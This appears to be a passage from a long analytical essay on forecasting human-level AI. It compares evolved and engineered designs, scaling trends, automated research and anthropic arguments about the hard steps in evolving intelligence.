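Ho and colleagues' scale allows a more detailed check of Yudkowsky's own guess that an enlarged GPT would level off at about GPT-4. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Their formula converts these scores into the length of task a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a person. It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 23 minutes for GPT-4.5 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

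GPT-4.5 is the most useful of the three for testing the guess because OpenAI made it mainly by enlarging pretraining, whereas GPT-5 was also trained extensively to work through problems step by step. GPT-4.5 achieved nearly half of the gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5 without that extra training. The guess therefore looks wrong, although OpenAI had presumably also improved its data and methods by then.

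He also expected some new approach to replace the one Cotra was extrapolating. Alexander thinks this hasn't happened, and counts the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 as a bend in the trend. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' scores rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Their method isn't very reliable, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But a forecaster who extended the straight line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, because a new way of training was about to arrive.

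### When the researcher is a program

All these forecasts treat research as something people do, but AI systems now do some of it. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared several of them with human researchers on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reports that when both had about four hours, the best systems scored about as well as the people, at roughly a tenth of the cost. When both had longer, the people improved much more.

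The comparison is already old, and later systems can complete much longer tasks. It also covers a narrow part of research. People had chosen the problems and defined how to score each one, so the systems didn't have to decide what was worth investigating. Researchers whom Epoch interviewed disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work, but they agreed that in the short term it would take over programming before tasks such as forming hypotheses.

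If AI systems take over most of the research, Davidson's *r* becomes much more important. Better methods would produce more capable or more numerous AI researchers, who would find further improvements. In the simplest models, each round of improvement comes faster than the last when *r* is above 1, and the process dies down when *r* is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The Epoch AI piece suggests that correcting these estimates for faster measured progress would raise them several-fold, but that they also wrongly include gains that came from larger training runs. It leans towards the view that a shortage of computation would prevent an explosive acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of progress in a year.

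How much automated researchers could help also depends on the kind of improvement. Patel and Han report a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that they could be good at improving data, since they could train small models on different collections of text and keep whichever collection worked best. Other discoveries need larger experiments. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Kaplan's rule for choosing the size of a model was one such idea. A program limited to the sizes he tested could have repeated his experiments thousands of times without finding much reason to prefer Hoffmann's rule.

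## Whether different searches reach the same designs

Evolution, machine training and human research might produce designs that work quite differently but perform equally well, just as quartz and clockwork watches can keep equally good time. Using the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second to estimate what computer a human-level AI will need assumes that the AI will get about as much performance from each operation as the brain does. Separate evidence is needed to expect the AI to reason or make mistakes as people do, because that assumes its internal structure is similar to the brain's.

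### A kidney on half a watt

Cotra wanted to know how efficiently an AI would use computation compared with a brain, so she looked at how other engineered designs compare with evolved ones. Paul Christiano, who helped with her report, had collected rough estimates:

| Engineered design | Measure | Compared with the evolved design |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight converted | 10 times better |
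| Artificial heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Operations per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Moving machinery | Energy used | 100 times worse |
| Storing energy as fuel | Time to repay the energy spent on building it | 100 times worse |
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
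| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy spent on building it | 10,000 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Energy spent on manufacture | 10,000 times worse |

Christiano thought human designs typically needed 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as evolved ones for the same performance, and that this gap was surprisingly consistent. Astral Codex Ten questioned the consistency because the estimates span five orders of magnitude. Cotra compared existing AI programs with animals that seemed to have similar computing power. For example, she judged a StarCraft program and a honeybee about equally impressive. She estimated that human-level AI would need ten times the computing power of the human brain, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

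One wrong assumption can change these estimates a lot. A dialysis machine draws two or three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages about 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys use about half a watt, because they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass and the whole body uses 80 watts. But kidneys use an unusual amount of energy for their size. Physiologists put their share of the body's resting energy at 7 to 10%, or 6 to 8 watts, so the machine uses only 20 to 30 times as much power as the kidneys.

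Other rows depend on how one combines several measurements. The camera sensor used ten times as much power as an eye, responded a tenth as quickly and had a hundredth of the precision. Multiplying these differences gives a 10,000-fold gap, which Christiano reduced a little because the eye doesn't achieve its best resolution, speed and sensitivity all at once. For manufacturing, he converted prices into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, and thought this might exaggerate evolution's lead by up to a factor of ten.

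The sample also leaves out functions that engineers can't yet perform at all. Christiano noted that many of the liver's functions are too poorly understood to copy, and that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than a real one would often be useless to a patient, so few people try to build one.

Even a consistent gap between evolved and engineered designs would hold only at one point in time. By Christiano's figures, a V100 GPU from 2017 does about 1.7 × 10^11 operations per joule and a brain does 5 × 10^13, about 300 times as many, before he adjusted for differences in precision and wiring. An ordinary processor from 2000 did 2.5 × 10^7, so the brain then did two million times as many. A forecast made in 2000 that treated this gap as fixed would have been wrong by nearly four orders of magnitude by 2017.

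### What an albatross gets from the wind

Flight is easier to measure than kidney function. AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, compared two animals with nine machines in *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020). Its two measures of energy efficiency gave very different results.

Animals fly much farther than machines per unit of energy. A monarch butterfly flies 100 to 600 kilometres on a kilojoule, while the best machine, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic, flies 32 metres and a Boeing 747 flies two millimetres. But a monarch weighs about half a gram and a 747 around 300 tonnes, and multiplying distance by mass removes most of the animals' advantage. The wandering albatross then scores 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule, two to eight times the 747's 0.39 to 0.83. Several machines, including the 747, score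 higher than the butterfly by this measure.

Physics helps to explain why the scores that include mass are so close. In level flight, an aircraft must push against drag, which equals its weight divided by its glide ratio (how many metres it glides forward for each metre it drops). So:

mass × distance ÷ energy = glide ratio × efficiency ÷ 9.8

A 747 has a glide ratio of about 17 and an efficiency of about 35%, meaning that about 35% of the fuel's energy pushes the aircraft forward. Multiplying the two and dividing by 9.8, the strength of gravity, gives 0.61, the middle of AI Impacts' range. The same law applies to birds and airliners, which limits how far apart their scores can be.

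By the same formula, much of the albatross's lead seems to come from the wind. Its middle score of 2.2 would require a glide ratio times efficiency of nearly 22. An albatross glides a little over 20 metres for each metre it drops, so in still air it couldn't reach 2.2 even with perfect muscles. Real muscles turn perhaps a fifth to a quarter of their fuel into work, which would give it a score of about 0.5, slightly below the 747. The albatross makes up the difference with energy it gains by soaring on the wind, which AI Impacts didn't count. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020) notes that the estimate relies on the bird's ground speed, which depends on the wind. Wind also seems central to how the monarch butterfly flies, according to *Flights of wonder*, a blog post about the project. Even without counting the wind, the post says, a monarch can probably fly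 at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

In October 2022, AI Impacts (2020) added the Airbus Zephyr S to its table, which put engineering ahead of evolution on the measure that includes mass. The Zephyr S is an unmanned aircraft that weighs 75 kilograms and, according to Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun*, runs entirely on solar power. Its score of 111.7 is about 50 times the albatross's.

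That score is far too high to be a fair measure of efficiency, since it would require a glide ratio of more than 1,000, and the best gliders manage about 70. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides the 56,000 kilometres that the Zephyr flew in 26 days by the energy in one full battery, although solar panels recharged the battery during the flight. If the aircraft emptied the battery every night and used the same amount of energy again each day, its score would fall to about 2.1, almost the same as the albatross's. The update therefore doesn't show that engineers have overtaken evolution. Both scores also leave out energy that the aircraft and the bird collect from their surroundings.

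### Sunlight into sugar

Solar cells are the one case in Christiano's table where engineers lead, but the usual comparison understates how well plants do. A solar cell's efficiency is the electrical power it produces in bright sunlight divided by the power of that light. A crop's efficiency is usually the energy in a year's harvest divided by the energy of all the sunlight that fell on the field that year. Unlike a solar cell, the plant also builds itself and stores the energy as chemicals.

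Plants store the energy they capture, so Blankenship, Tiede and Barber (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, compared them with solar panels that also store energy, by splitting water to make hydrogen. They started with panels that were 18% efficient, allowed for changes in the sun's angle over the year, and multiplied by the 80% efficiency of the equipment that splits water. This gave about 14%, or 10 to 11% after losses from mismatched voltages. Crops rarely exceed 1% over a year, so the panels are about ten times as efficient. But the best plants reach 4.3% during rapid growth, which reduces the gap to two or three times.

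Cannell, who defends biology's efficiency, has argued for comparing solar cells with an earlier stage of photosynthesis. Cells can turn up to 28% of the energy in sunlight into ATP, the molecule they use as short-term fuel, before they lose energy making sugar. That is about as efficient as a good solar cell. Another commenter thought this comparison was uninformative because ATP can't power an electricity grid.

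Engineers have since made solar cells more efficient. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists a silicon cell with an efficiency of 27.9%, and pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) reports a record for a cell that stacks two materials. These are laboratory records. NLR's *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, for instance, requires tests under a standard spectrum of light at 25°C, conditions rarely found on a roof.

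The silicon record is 83% of the 33.7% theoretical limit for a cell made from one light-absorbing material. Blankenship and colleagues calculate that plants in rapid growth reach 70 to 75% of what their own chemistry allows. Each search has come fairly close to the best result for its kind of design, but the limits are very different, and evolution kept a design with a low one. Plants use two light-absorbing systems that compete for the same colours, which nearly halves the efficiency they could have, and they inherited some of their chemistry from ancestors that didn't use light at all.

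### Complicated birds and simple aeroplanes

Evolved designs usually look much more complicated than the engineered ones that replace them. Kokotajlo uses birds and planes to argue that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that human-level AI will be hard to build. Once engines were light and powerful enough, a plane needed only a rigid wing, a propeller and a way to steer. It did not need a bird's feathers, hollow bones or joints that let the wings change shape throughout each stroke, though a sceptic in 1900 could have listed all of these as problems for engineers to solve.

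Kokotajlo's point is about what evolution would have produced in either case. It refines whatever already works, for millions of years, and it has no reason to keep the result simple or easy to understand. Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of the brain would be enough for human-level AI. He says the brain would look exactly as it does now. In terms of probability:

new odds that a simple design works = old odds × P(complex brain, if a simple design works) ÷ P(complex brain, if only a complex one works)

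If both probabilities are close to 1, observing a complex brain hardly changes the odds.

The argument defeats an objection to AI arriving soon, but it doesn't show that a simple design exists. Planes also do a simpler job than birds, which have to feed themselves, land on branches and reproduce. Some evolved functions may stay hard to engineer. People have understood wings for over a century but still can't build a full replacement for a liver. A reader of Kokotajlo's argument asked whether other machines also arrived as soon as one key quantity, such as engine power, reached biology's level. Nobody has answered this with a proper sample. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* lists more than thirty problems, from jumping to detecting sound, and proposes comparing evolution's best solutions with the first engineered ones that performed as well, to see how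 similar they were, but it has no results.

The flight data support Kokotajlo on one point, that the first version of a machine can be inefficient and still do the job if somebody can supply the extra power. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew despite scoring about 0.04 kilogram-metres per joule, some 50 times worse than the albatross.

### Joules and operations

*Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* quotes Cannell's claim that evolution "reliably finds pareto optimal designs". A design is *Pareto-optimal* if no other design improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Cannell's examples are the brain; cells, which he says operate close to the minimum energy for computation; and eyes, which can detect single photons.

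This is a different claim from saying that biology gets within a factor of ten of the best possible performance, which is how the person who quotes him interprets it. A leaf that stores 1% of the year's sunlight could be Pareto-optimal if every more efficient leaf weighed more, needed more resources to grow or was more easily damaged.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires at its temperature. He took this as a sign that brains are far from the most efficient way to think. Cannell replied that the estimate was almost certainly wrong.

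Much of the disagreement is about what to count as one step of computation. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Yudkowsky's factor implies that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^16 erasures a second. But if it does 10^15 FLOP per second, and each FLOP needs 100 to 1,000 erasures, as Erdil assumed in his energy calculation, the brain uses only 7,000 to 70,000 times the minimum energy.

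Cannell also thinks Landauer's limit is the wrong standard for a practical computer, because a device running at the limit is very slow and makes frequent errors. Sending signals along wires also takes energy, and much of the brain is wiring. Allowing for all this, he estimates that the brain is close to the best any machine could do with similar parts. His critics answer that the energy a wire uses depends on its material and how it carries the signal, so it isn't a fundamental physical limit like Landauer's. They seem to be right, in which case Cannell's claim is only about how good a design made from neuron-like parts can be.

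Neither figure shows how much computation an AI needs. A brain could spend almost the minimum energy on each operation and still do a thousand times more operations than a better method would require. One commenter made this objection to Cannell, adding that neurons save energy by working more slowly. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky had brought up energy and used it as evidence of general inefficiency. That is a fair reply to Yudkowsky, but the commenter's distinction between energy per operation and the number of operations still stands. If Cannell is right about energy, engineers shouldn't expect to build computers that do millions of times more operations per watt than a brain, but his argument doesn't address whether the brain's methods need more operations than necessary.

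### Stripes, neighbours and skulls

Systems that perform similarly can have different structures, so researchers have to compare their internal workings. The clearest match is in vision. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in a cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. The first layer of AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, learned to detect much the same striped patterns without being programmed to do so. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already shown in 1996 that a program could learn such patterns by finding an efficient way to describe photographs of nature. The likely explanation is that the pictures contain so many edges that almost any good method of describing them will start with edges.

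The similarity extends beyond the first layer. Daniel Yamins and colleagues (2014) showed monkeys and neural networks the same images. The networks that were best at recognising objects were also best at predicting the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area. The best network had been trained only to recognise objects, yet it explained about half of the predictable variation in that activity.

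Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks all converge on one way of representing the world as they improve. They gave pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then measured how often the same items were close neighbours in both models. The overlap increased as language models got better, but the highest score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflects a weak match or a strong one obscured by noise.

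Critics have since questioned the measurements. Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2025) reanalysed studies that used language models to predict brain activity, and found that simple features, such as a word's position in the text and how quickly the words arrived, could account for much of the predictive accuracy. Some of the apparent similarity between models and brains therefore came from the timing of the experiment. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that making a network wider or deeper can raise its similarity scores even when there is no real relationship. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

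*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, compares an evolutionary search with gradient descent. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred small picture-drawing networks by choosing the images they liked and letting the program mutate them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The two kinds produced almost identical images, including one of a skull, but worked very differently. Changing a single weight in the evolved skull network could open the skull's mouth or close an eye, whereas changing one in the trained network usually distorted the whole picture.

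The example shows that two searches can reach the same output with different structures. But it involves only a few tiny networks, and the difference in structure may have little to do with whether a search uses selection or gradients. Picbreeder's visitors had no target in mind and moved from one interesting image to the next, while gradient descent was given the finished skull as its target from the start.

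### Human openings and inhuman mistakes

Board games are a good place to compare what people and machines discover, because both play by the same rules and with the same objective. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched its network for concepts that human players use and found many, such as the relative value of the pieces and king safety. AlphaZero also settled on several openings that grandmasters already favoured.

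AlphaZero and human chess players arrived at similar opening moves by different routes. Early human players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and alternatives became popular over centuries. AlphaZero began by trying all the first moves about equally and gradually narrowed its choice.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people play in the corners. It later dropped some of them for variations that professionals hadn't considered. It was also slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences of forced moves that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A person can see the pattern and extend it across the board, whereas the program had to learn it from the results of games.

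People and Go programs can also agree about good moves in normal games but evaluate positions very differently. Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, and the new program beat KataGo in over 97% of games. Its main trick was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the group, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. The attacking program was weak enough to lose to ordinary amateurs, but a strong amateur learned the trick and beat top programs with it.

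### Five hundred million years in a test tube

In January 2025, the company EvolutionaryScale described its model ESM3 in a paper called "Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model". ESM3 represents a protein as text whose letters are amino acids, the units from which cells build proteins. Its developers trained it on 2.8 billion natural proteins, using about 10^24 FLOP, to fill in missing parts of their sequences and shapes. They then prompted it to generate a new fluorescent protein, one that glows like those in jellyfish and corals.

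The final design, esmGFP, glows about as brightly as natural fluorescent proteins. It differs from the closest known fluorescent protein at 96 of its 229 amino acids, so the two are 58% identical. The researchers converted this figure into years using fluorescent proteins from corals and anemones. Biologists have estimates of when those species separated, so the researchers could plot the similarity between two species' proteins against the time since their last common ancestor. A similarity of 58% corresponded to more than 500 million years.

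Years of evolution are a reasonable way to express how far apart two proteins are, but they don't measure how much searching ESM3 replaced. Most of the changes in the animals' proteins probably made little difference and spread by luck, while selection removed the ones that stopped the protein from glowing. Selection didn't favour proteins for being different from their ancestors'. ESM3's achievement was to produce a protein that differs so much from natural ones and still glows. A random string of 229 amino acids would be even less similar to any natural protein, and so would convert to more years of evolution, but it would almost certainly do nothing.

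ESM3 also relied heavily on the results of evolution. It had learned from billions of natural proteins, and the researchers gave it the amino acids needed for the glowing part and some of the shape around them, both taken from a natural protein. They tested a first batch of candidates in the laboratory and found a design that was distant from known proteins but about 50 times dimmer than normal. They then had ESM3 start from that design to produce a second batch, which they also tested. The figure of 500 million years therefore can't be used to convert between amounts of training and amounts of evolution, because the training run began with the results of a much longer search.

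esmGFP has the same barrel shape as its natural relatives and produces light in the same way, although more than two-fifths of its amino acids differ from theirs. The design stayed the same partly because the researchers had asked for it.

### Forty-nine multiplications, then forty-eight

Matrix multiplication has no natural version to copy. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works on 4-by-4 matrices if each is treated as a 2-by-2 grid of 2-by-2 matrices, which reduces the count from 64 to 7 × 7 = 49.

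The saving grows with the size of the matrix, because each entry can itself be a matrix. This only works if the method doesn't assume that *a* × *b* equals *b* × *a*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method uses only 46 multiplications, but it relies on that assumption, so programmers can't apply it to matrices whose entries are matrices.

| Year | Found by | Multiplications for 4-by-4 | Where it works |
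|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 49 | All numbers |
| 2022 | AlphaTensor | 47 | Only arithmetic with 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers, and so ordinary ones too |
| 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | 48 | Without complex numbers |

DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a game and learned to play it as AlphaZero had learned chess. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines all three kinds of search. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. To find multiplication methods, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that used gradients to search for them. People wrote the first version of that program and the test.

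AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, even when the matrices contained only ordinary numbers. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had converted it into a method that uses only fractions, by applying a transformation that changes a method's form but not what it computes. These researchers built on a machine's result, much as engineers had earlier drawn on birds.

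Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves only about 2% of them at each stage. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, six stages reduce their total by about 12%, and the additions may cancel the benefit. Judged by their results, the searches are nearly equal, although they occurred over half a century apart and worked in completely different ways.

For matrix multiplication, mathematicians also know how many different designs are equally good, which nobody knows for minds. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that every method for multiplying 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications can be transformed into Strassen's, so any search that succeeds must find the same design. For 3-by-3 matrices the best known count is 23 multiplications, and researchers have found more than 17,000 methods that achieve it and can't be transformed into one another. AlphaTensor found over 14,000 such methods for 4-by-4 matrices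 with 49 multiplications. Two successful searches on either of these larger problems will probably end with different designs.

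## Whether evolution's success is a fair sample

The ceiling argument assumes that the computation evolution used on Earth would normally be enough to produce intelligence, but we know only that it was enough once. If intelligence evolves on just one in a million planets that have worms, observers on that planet will still find that it evolved there, and nobody will be on the other 999,999 to see that it didn't. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observers see only worlds that contain observers.

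In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could exist in a world without bats or dolphins, so if sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect not to find any. We do find it, so it probably isn't extremely hard to evolve. The same reasoning fails for intelligence, because people couldn't have found themselves in a world without it.

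### A million planets' worth of worms

Suppose that evolution succeeds on one planet in a million, and that each planet's animals do as much computation as Earth's, about 10^41 FLOP. Each rerun of evolution then has a one-in-a-million chance of success, so success takes a million reruns on average, which require 10^47 FLOP. There is an even chance of success within about 690,000 reruns, and a 5% chance of no success after three million.

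Ahuja and Schmidt credit Erdil with an allowance for luck of up to six orders of magnitude, which covers success rates down to one in a million. A rate of one in 10^20 would require an allowance of twenty orders of magnitude. We can't tell which rate is right from evolution's success on Earth alone.

The full million-fold increase applies only if researchers have to repeat everything after each failure. They don't have to if evolution's luck came before nervous systems existed. For example, even if life almost never starts, a programmer can skip that step by beginning with worms.

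If evolution got lucky late, reproducing that luck may not take much more computation either. Suppose the improbable step was from apes to humans. Researchers could save a copy of their simulated world as it stood six million years ago and rerun it from there. A million apes, each assumed to match a human brain's 10^15 FLOP per second, would use about 2 × 10^35 FLOP in that time. A million reruns would therefore take 2 × 10^41 FLOP, only twice as much as the single long run that produced the apes.

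Luck adds most to the computation needed to repeat evolution when nobody can recognise it until much later. Perhaps only one early nervous system in a million can develop into a human brain, although all of them work equally well in worms. Researchers would then have to simulate each one to the end to find the right one, and the search really would take 10^47 FLOP.

### The premise that evolution found it easy

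Shulman and Bostrom set out the evolutionary argument in a way that shows where luck comes in:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before too long.

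The version of the argument in which engineers rerun selection replaces premises 3 and 4 with a claim about computing power, but it still needs premise 2. To test that premise, Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead all the way from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces such intelligence.

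They also made their own estimate of the computation, eight years before Cotra's. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and added a factor of ten for other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. More detailed models take thousands of times more, while models that treat groups of neurons together take less. They calculated that a computer would need to do between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

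The inputs Shulman and Bostrom list actually multiply to about 10^34 FLOP per second at the low end. Over a year's run, the corrected range is about 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's 10^41 is close to the bottom. The fastest supercomputer of the time did 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. Another century at that rate would add 15 orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a rerun would be feasible only with a much more efficient search than evolution's. They could not say whether better design would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

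### Ten rooms or a thousand

Whether premise 2 is reasonable depends partly on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the question with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each alone in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room number is between 1 and 10, and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

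Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she reasons as if she were picked at random from all the people who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Before she sees her room number, she considers heads and tails equally likely. After heads, everyone has a number between 1 and 10, but after tails only one person in a hundred does. Her low number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

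Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), her existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people like her exist. Before she sees her number, she considers tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her low number then cancels that advantage, leaving her at even odds.

The same reasoning applies to civilisations. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved civilisations, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether that is common or rare. The finding is therefore no evidence either way, provided the universe is large enough to contain a civilisation in both cases. Under SIA, it is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more civilisations.

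The difference matters a great deal for the cost of a rerun. Suppose a forecaster starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that every planet with life succeeds and that one in a million does:

| Assumption | Chance that success is rare | Average number of reruns needed |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 500,000 |
| SIA | 1 in a million | 2 |

(The average under SIA is 2 and not 1 because a one-in-a-million chance of needing a million reruns adds one more.)

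SIA can overwhelm almost any other evidence. If success were as rare as one in 10^1000 under the hard hypothesis, a forecaster who uses SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hypothesis is false, even if everything else they knew favoured the hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such strong conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also has the odd result that anyone who gives even a small probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

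SIA also gives weaker support to the ceiling than the table suggests. If advanced civilisations can simulate conscious people on computers, simulated people with our experiences might vastly outnumber evolved ones. The number of observers like us would then depend mainly on how much of the universe civilisations had taken over for their computers. If a galaxy had a hundred billion living planets and intelligence evolved on one in a million of them, it would produce 100,000 civilisations, which is plenty to fill it. Making intelligence easier to evolve would hardly add any observers. SIA would still rule out a success rate of one planet in 10^1000, but it may provide little evidence against one in a million, and a factor of a million is enough to make a rerun of evolution infeasible this century.

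### Five locks in an hour

Under SSA, a forecaster has to look for evidence undistorted by the selection effect. One candidate is when intelligence appeared. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that the time evolution had taken to produce intelligence was within a factor of about two of the time he thought the planet had available. He found this suspicious because the speed of evolution and the lifetime of a star have no obvious connection.

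Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved in much less time than the Sun's lifetime, it should have appeared on Earth much earlier. If it typically takes far longer, it never appears on most planets, and on the few where it does, it is likely to appear fairly late. A typical time close to the Sun's lifetime would be quite a coincidence, so he concluded that intelligence usually takes much longer to evolve than a planet's lifetime allows.

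His *hard-steps model* makes this precise. A hard step is a necessary event, such as the origin of life, that would be expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. For the lucky planets that finish within the habitable period *T*:

chance of having finished by time *t* = (*t* ÷ *T*)^*n*

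average finishing time = *T* × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for ten billion years. On that assumption, humans appeared about halfway through, which suggests one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) revised the period to about six billion years. On that estimate, humans appeared after five-sixths of the available time, which suggests between four and eight steps. Carter preferred five, or six if life began on Mars.

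His six hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human civilisation. The model predicts that hard steps will be roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between his last five range from about 0.6 to 1.3 billion years.

The model counts strongly against very large numbers of hard steps. If intelligence appeared 80% of the way through the habitable period, the first formula gives a 41% chance of finishing that early with four steps, 21% with seven, 1% with twenty and about two in ten billion with a hundred. Two hard steps are also unlikely to have occurred close together. With four in total, there is about a 0.4% chance that the last two both fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, although one hard step may have occurred in that time.

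The timing of evolution's steps gives almost no information about how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks' average times range from 0.01 to 100 hours, but we hear only from people who open all five within the hour. In one successful attempt, the three longest times were about 15, 17 and 19 minutes, so nobody could tell from them which lock normally takes an hour and which takes 100 hours. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about as long in a successful attempt.

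The same is true of planets. Suppose evolution has to complete four hard steps. If each normally takes ten times as long as the planet has, about one planet in 260,000 completes them all. If each takes a thousand times as long, about one in 24 trillion does. The successful planets have almost identical histories in both cases, so fossils can't show how many times a researcher should expect to rerun the steps before succeeding, though they can help limit estimates of how many hard steps there were.

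The model can also miss bad luck that doesn't cause delay. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear takes over and usually can't develop into anything intelligent. Most planets would then reach a dead end early, while the few that started with a better kind would proceed at an ordinary pace. Bad luck of this kind would require researchers to use a lot more computation, because they could identify a dead end only by running each design to completion.

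### Waiting for oxygen

Carter saw no particular reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve, but geologists can suggest several. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that conditions on Earth determined how long intelligence took to evolve.

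Their main example is oxygen. They estimate that people can live permanently only where there is at least 53 to 59% as much oxygen as at sea level today. Earth's atmosphere didn't reliably contain that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of the planet's history had passed, and fires need even more. On this view, humans appeared late because they couldn't have lived any earlier, and they arrived fairly soon after it became possible.

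Carter's result changes considerably if the period suitable for humans began 400 million years ago. If that period has another billion years to run, humans appeared 29% of the way through it. The chance of humans appearing that early is 29% if one hard step was needed and 0.7% if four were. The timing would then be no reason to believe there were any hard steps after the rise of oxygen.

Carter had already answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing out that living things produced the oxygen, so its slow rise may have been the result of a hard step rather than an outside delay. Mills and colleagues reply that in some models of the Earth's chemistry, oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that if the rise was improbable, a geological version of the hard-steps model would survive.

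They also question whether events that seem to have happened only once were really improbable. Other instances may have died out without trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bodies from bacteria about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had died out a billion years ago, biologists would almost certainly think that this step had happened only once. In other cases, the first organisms to succeed may have taken all the food or space, or changed the environment so that no others could follow.

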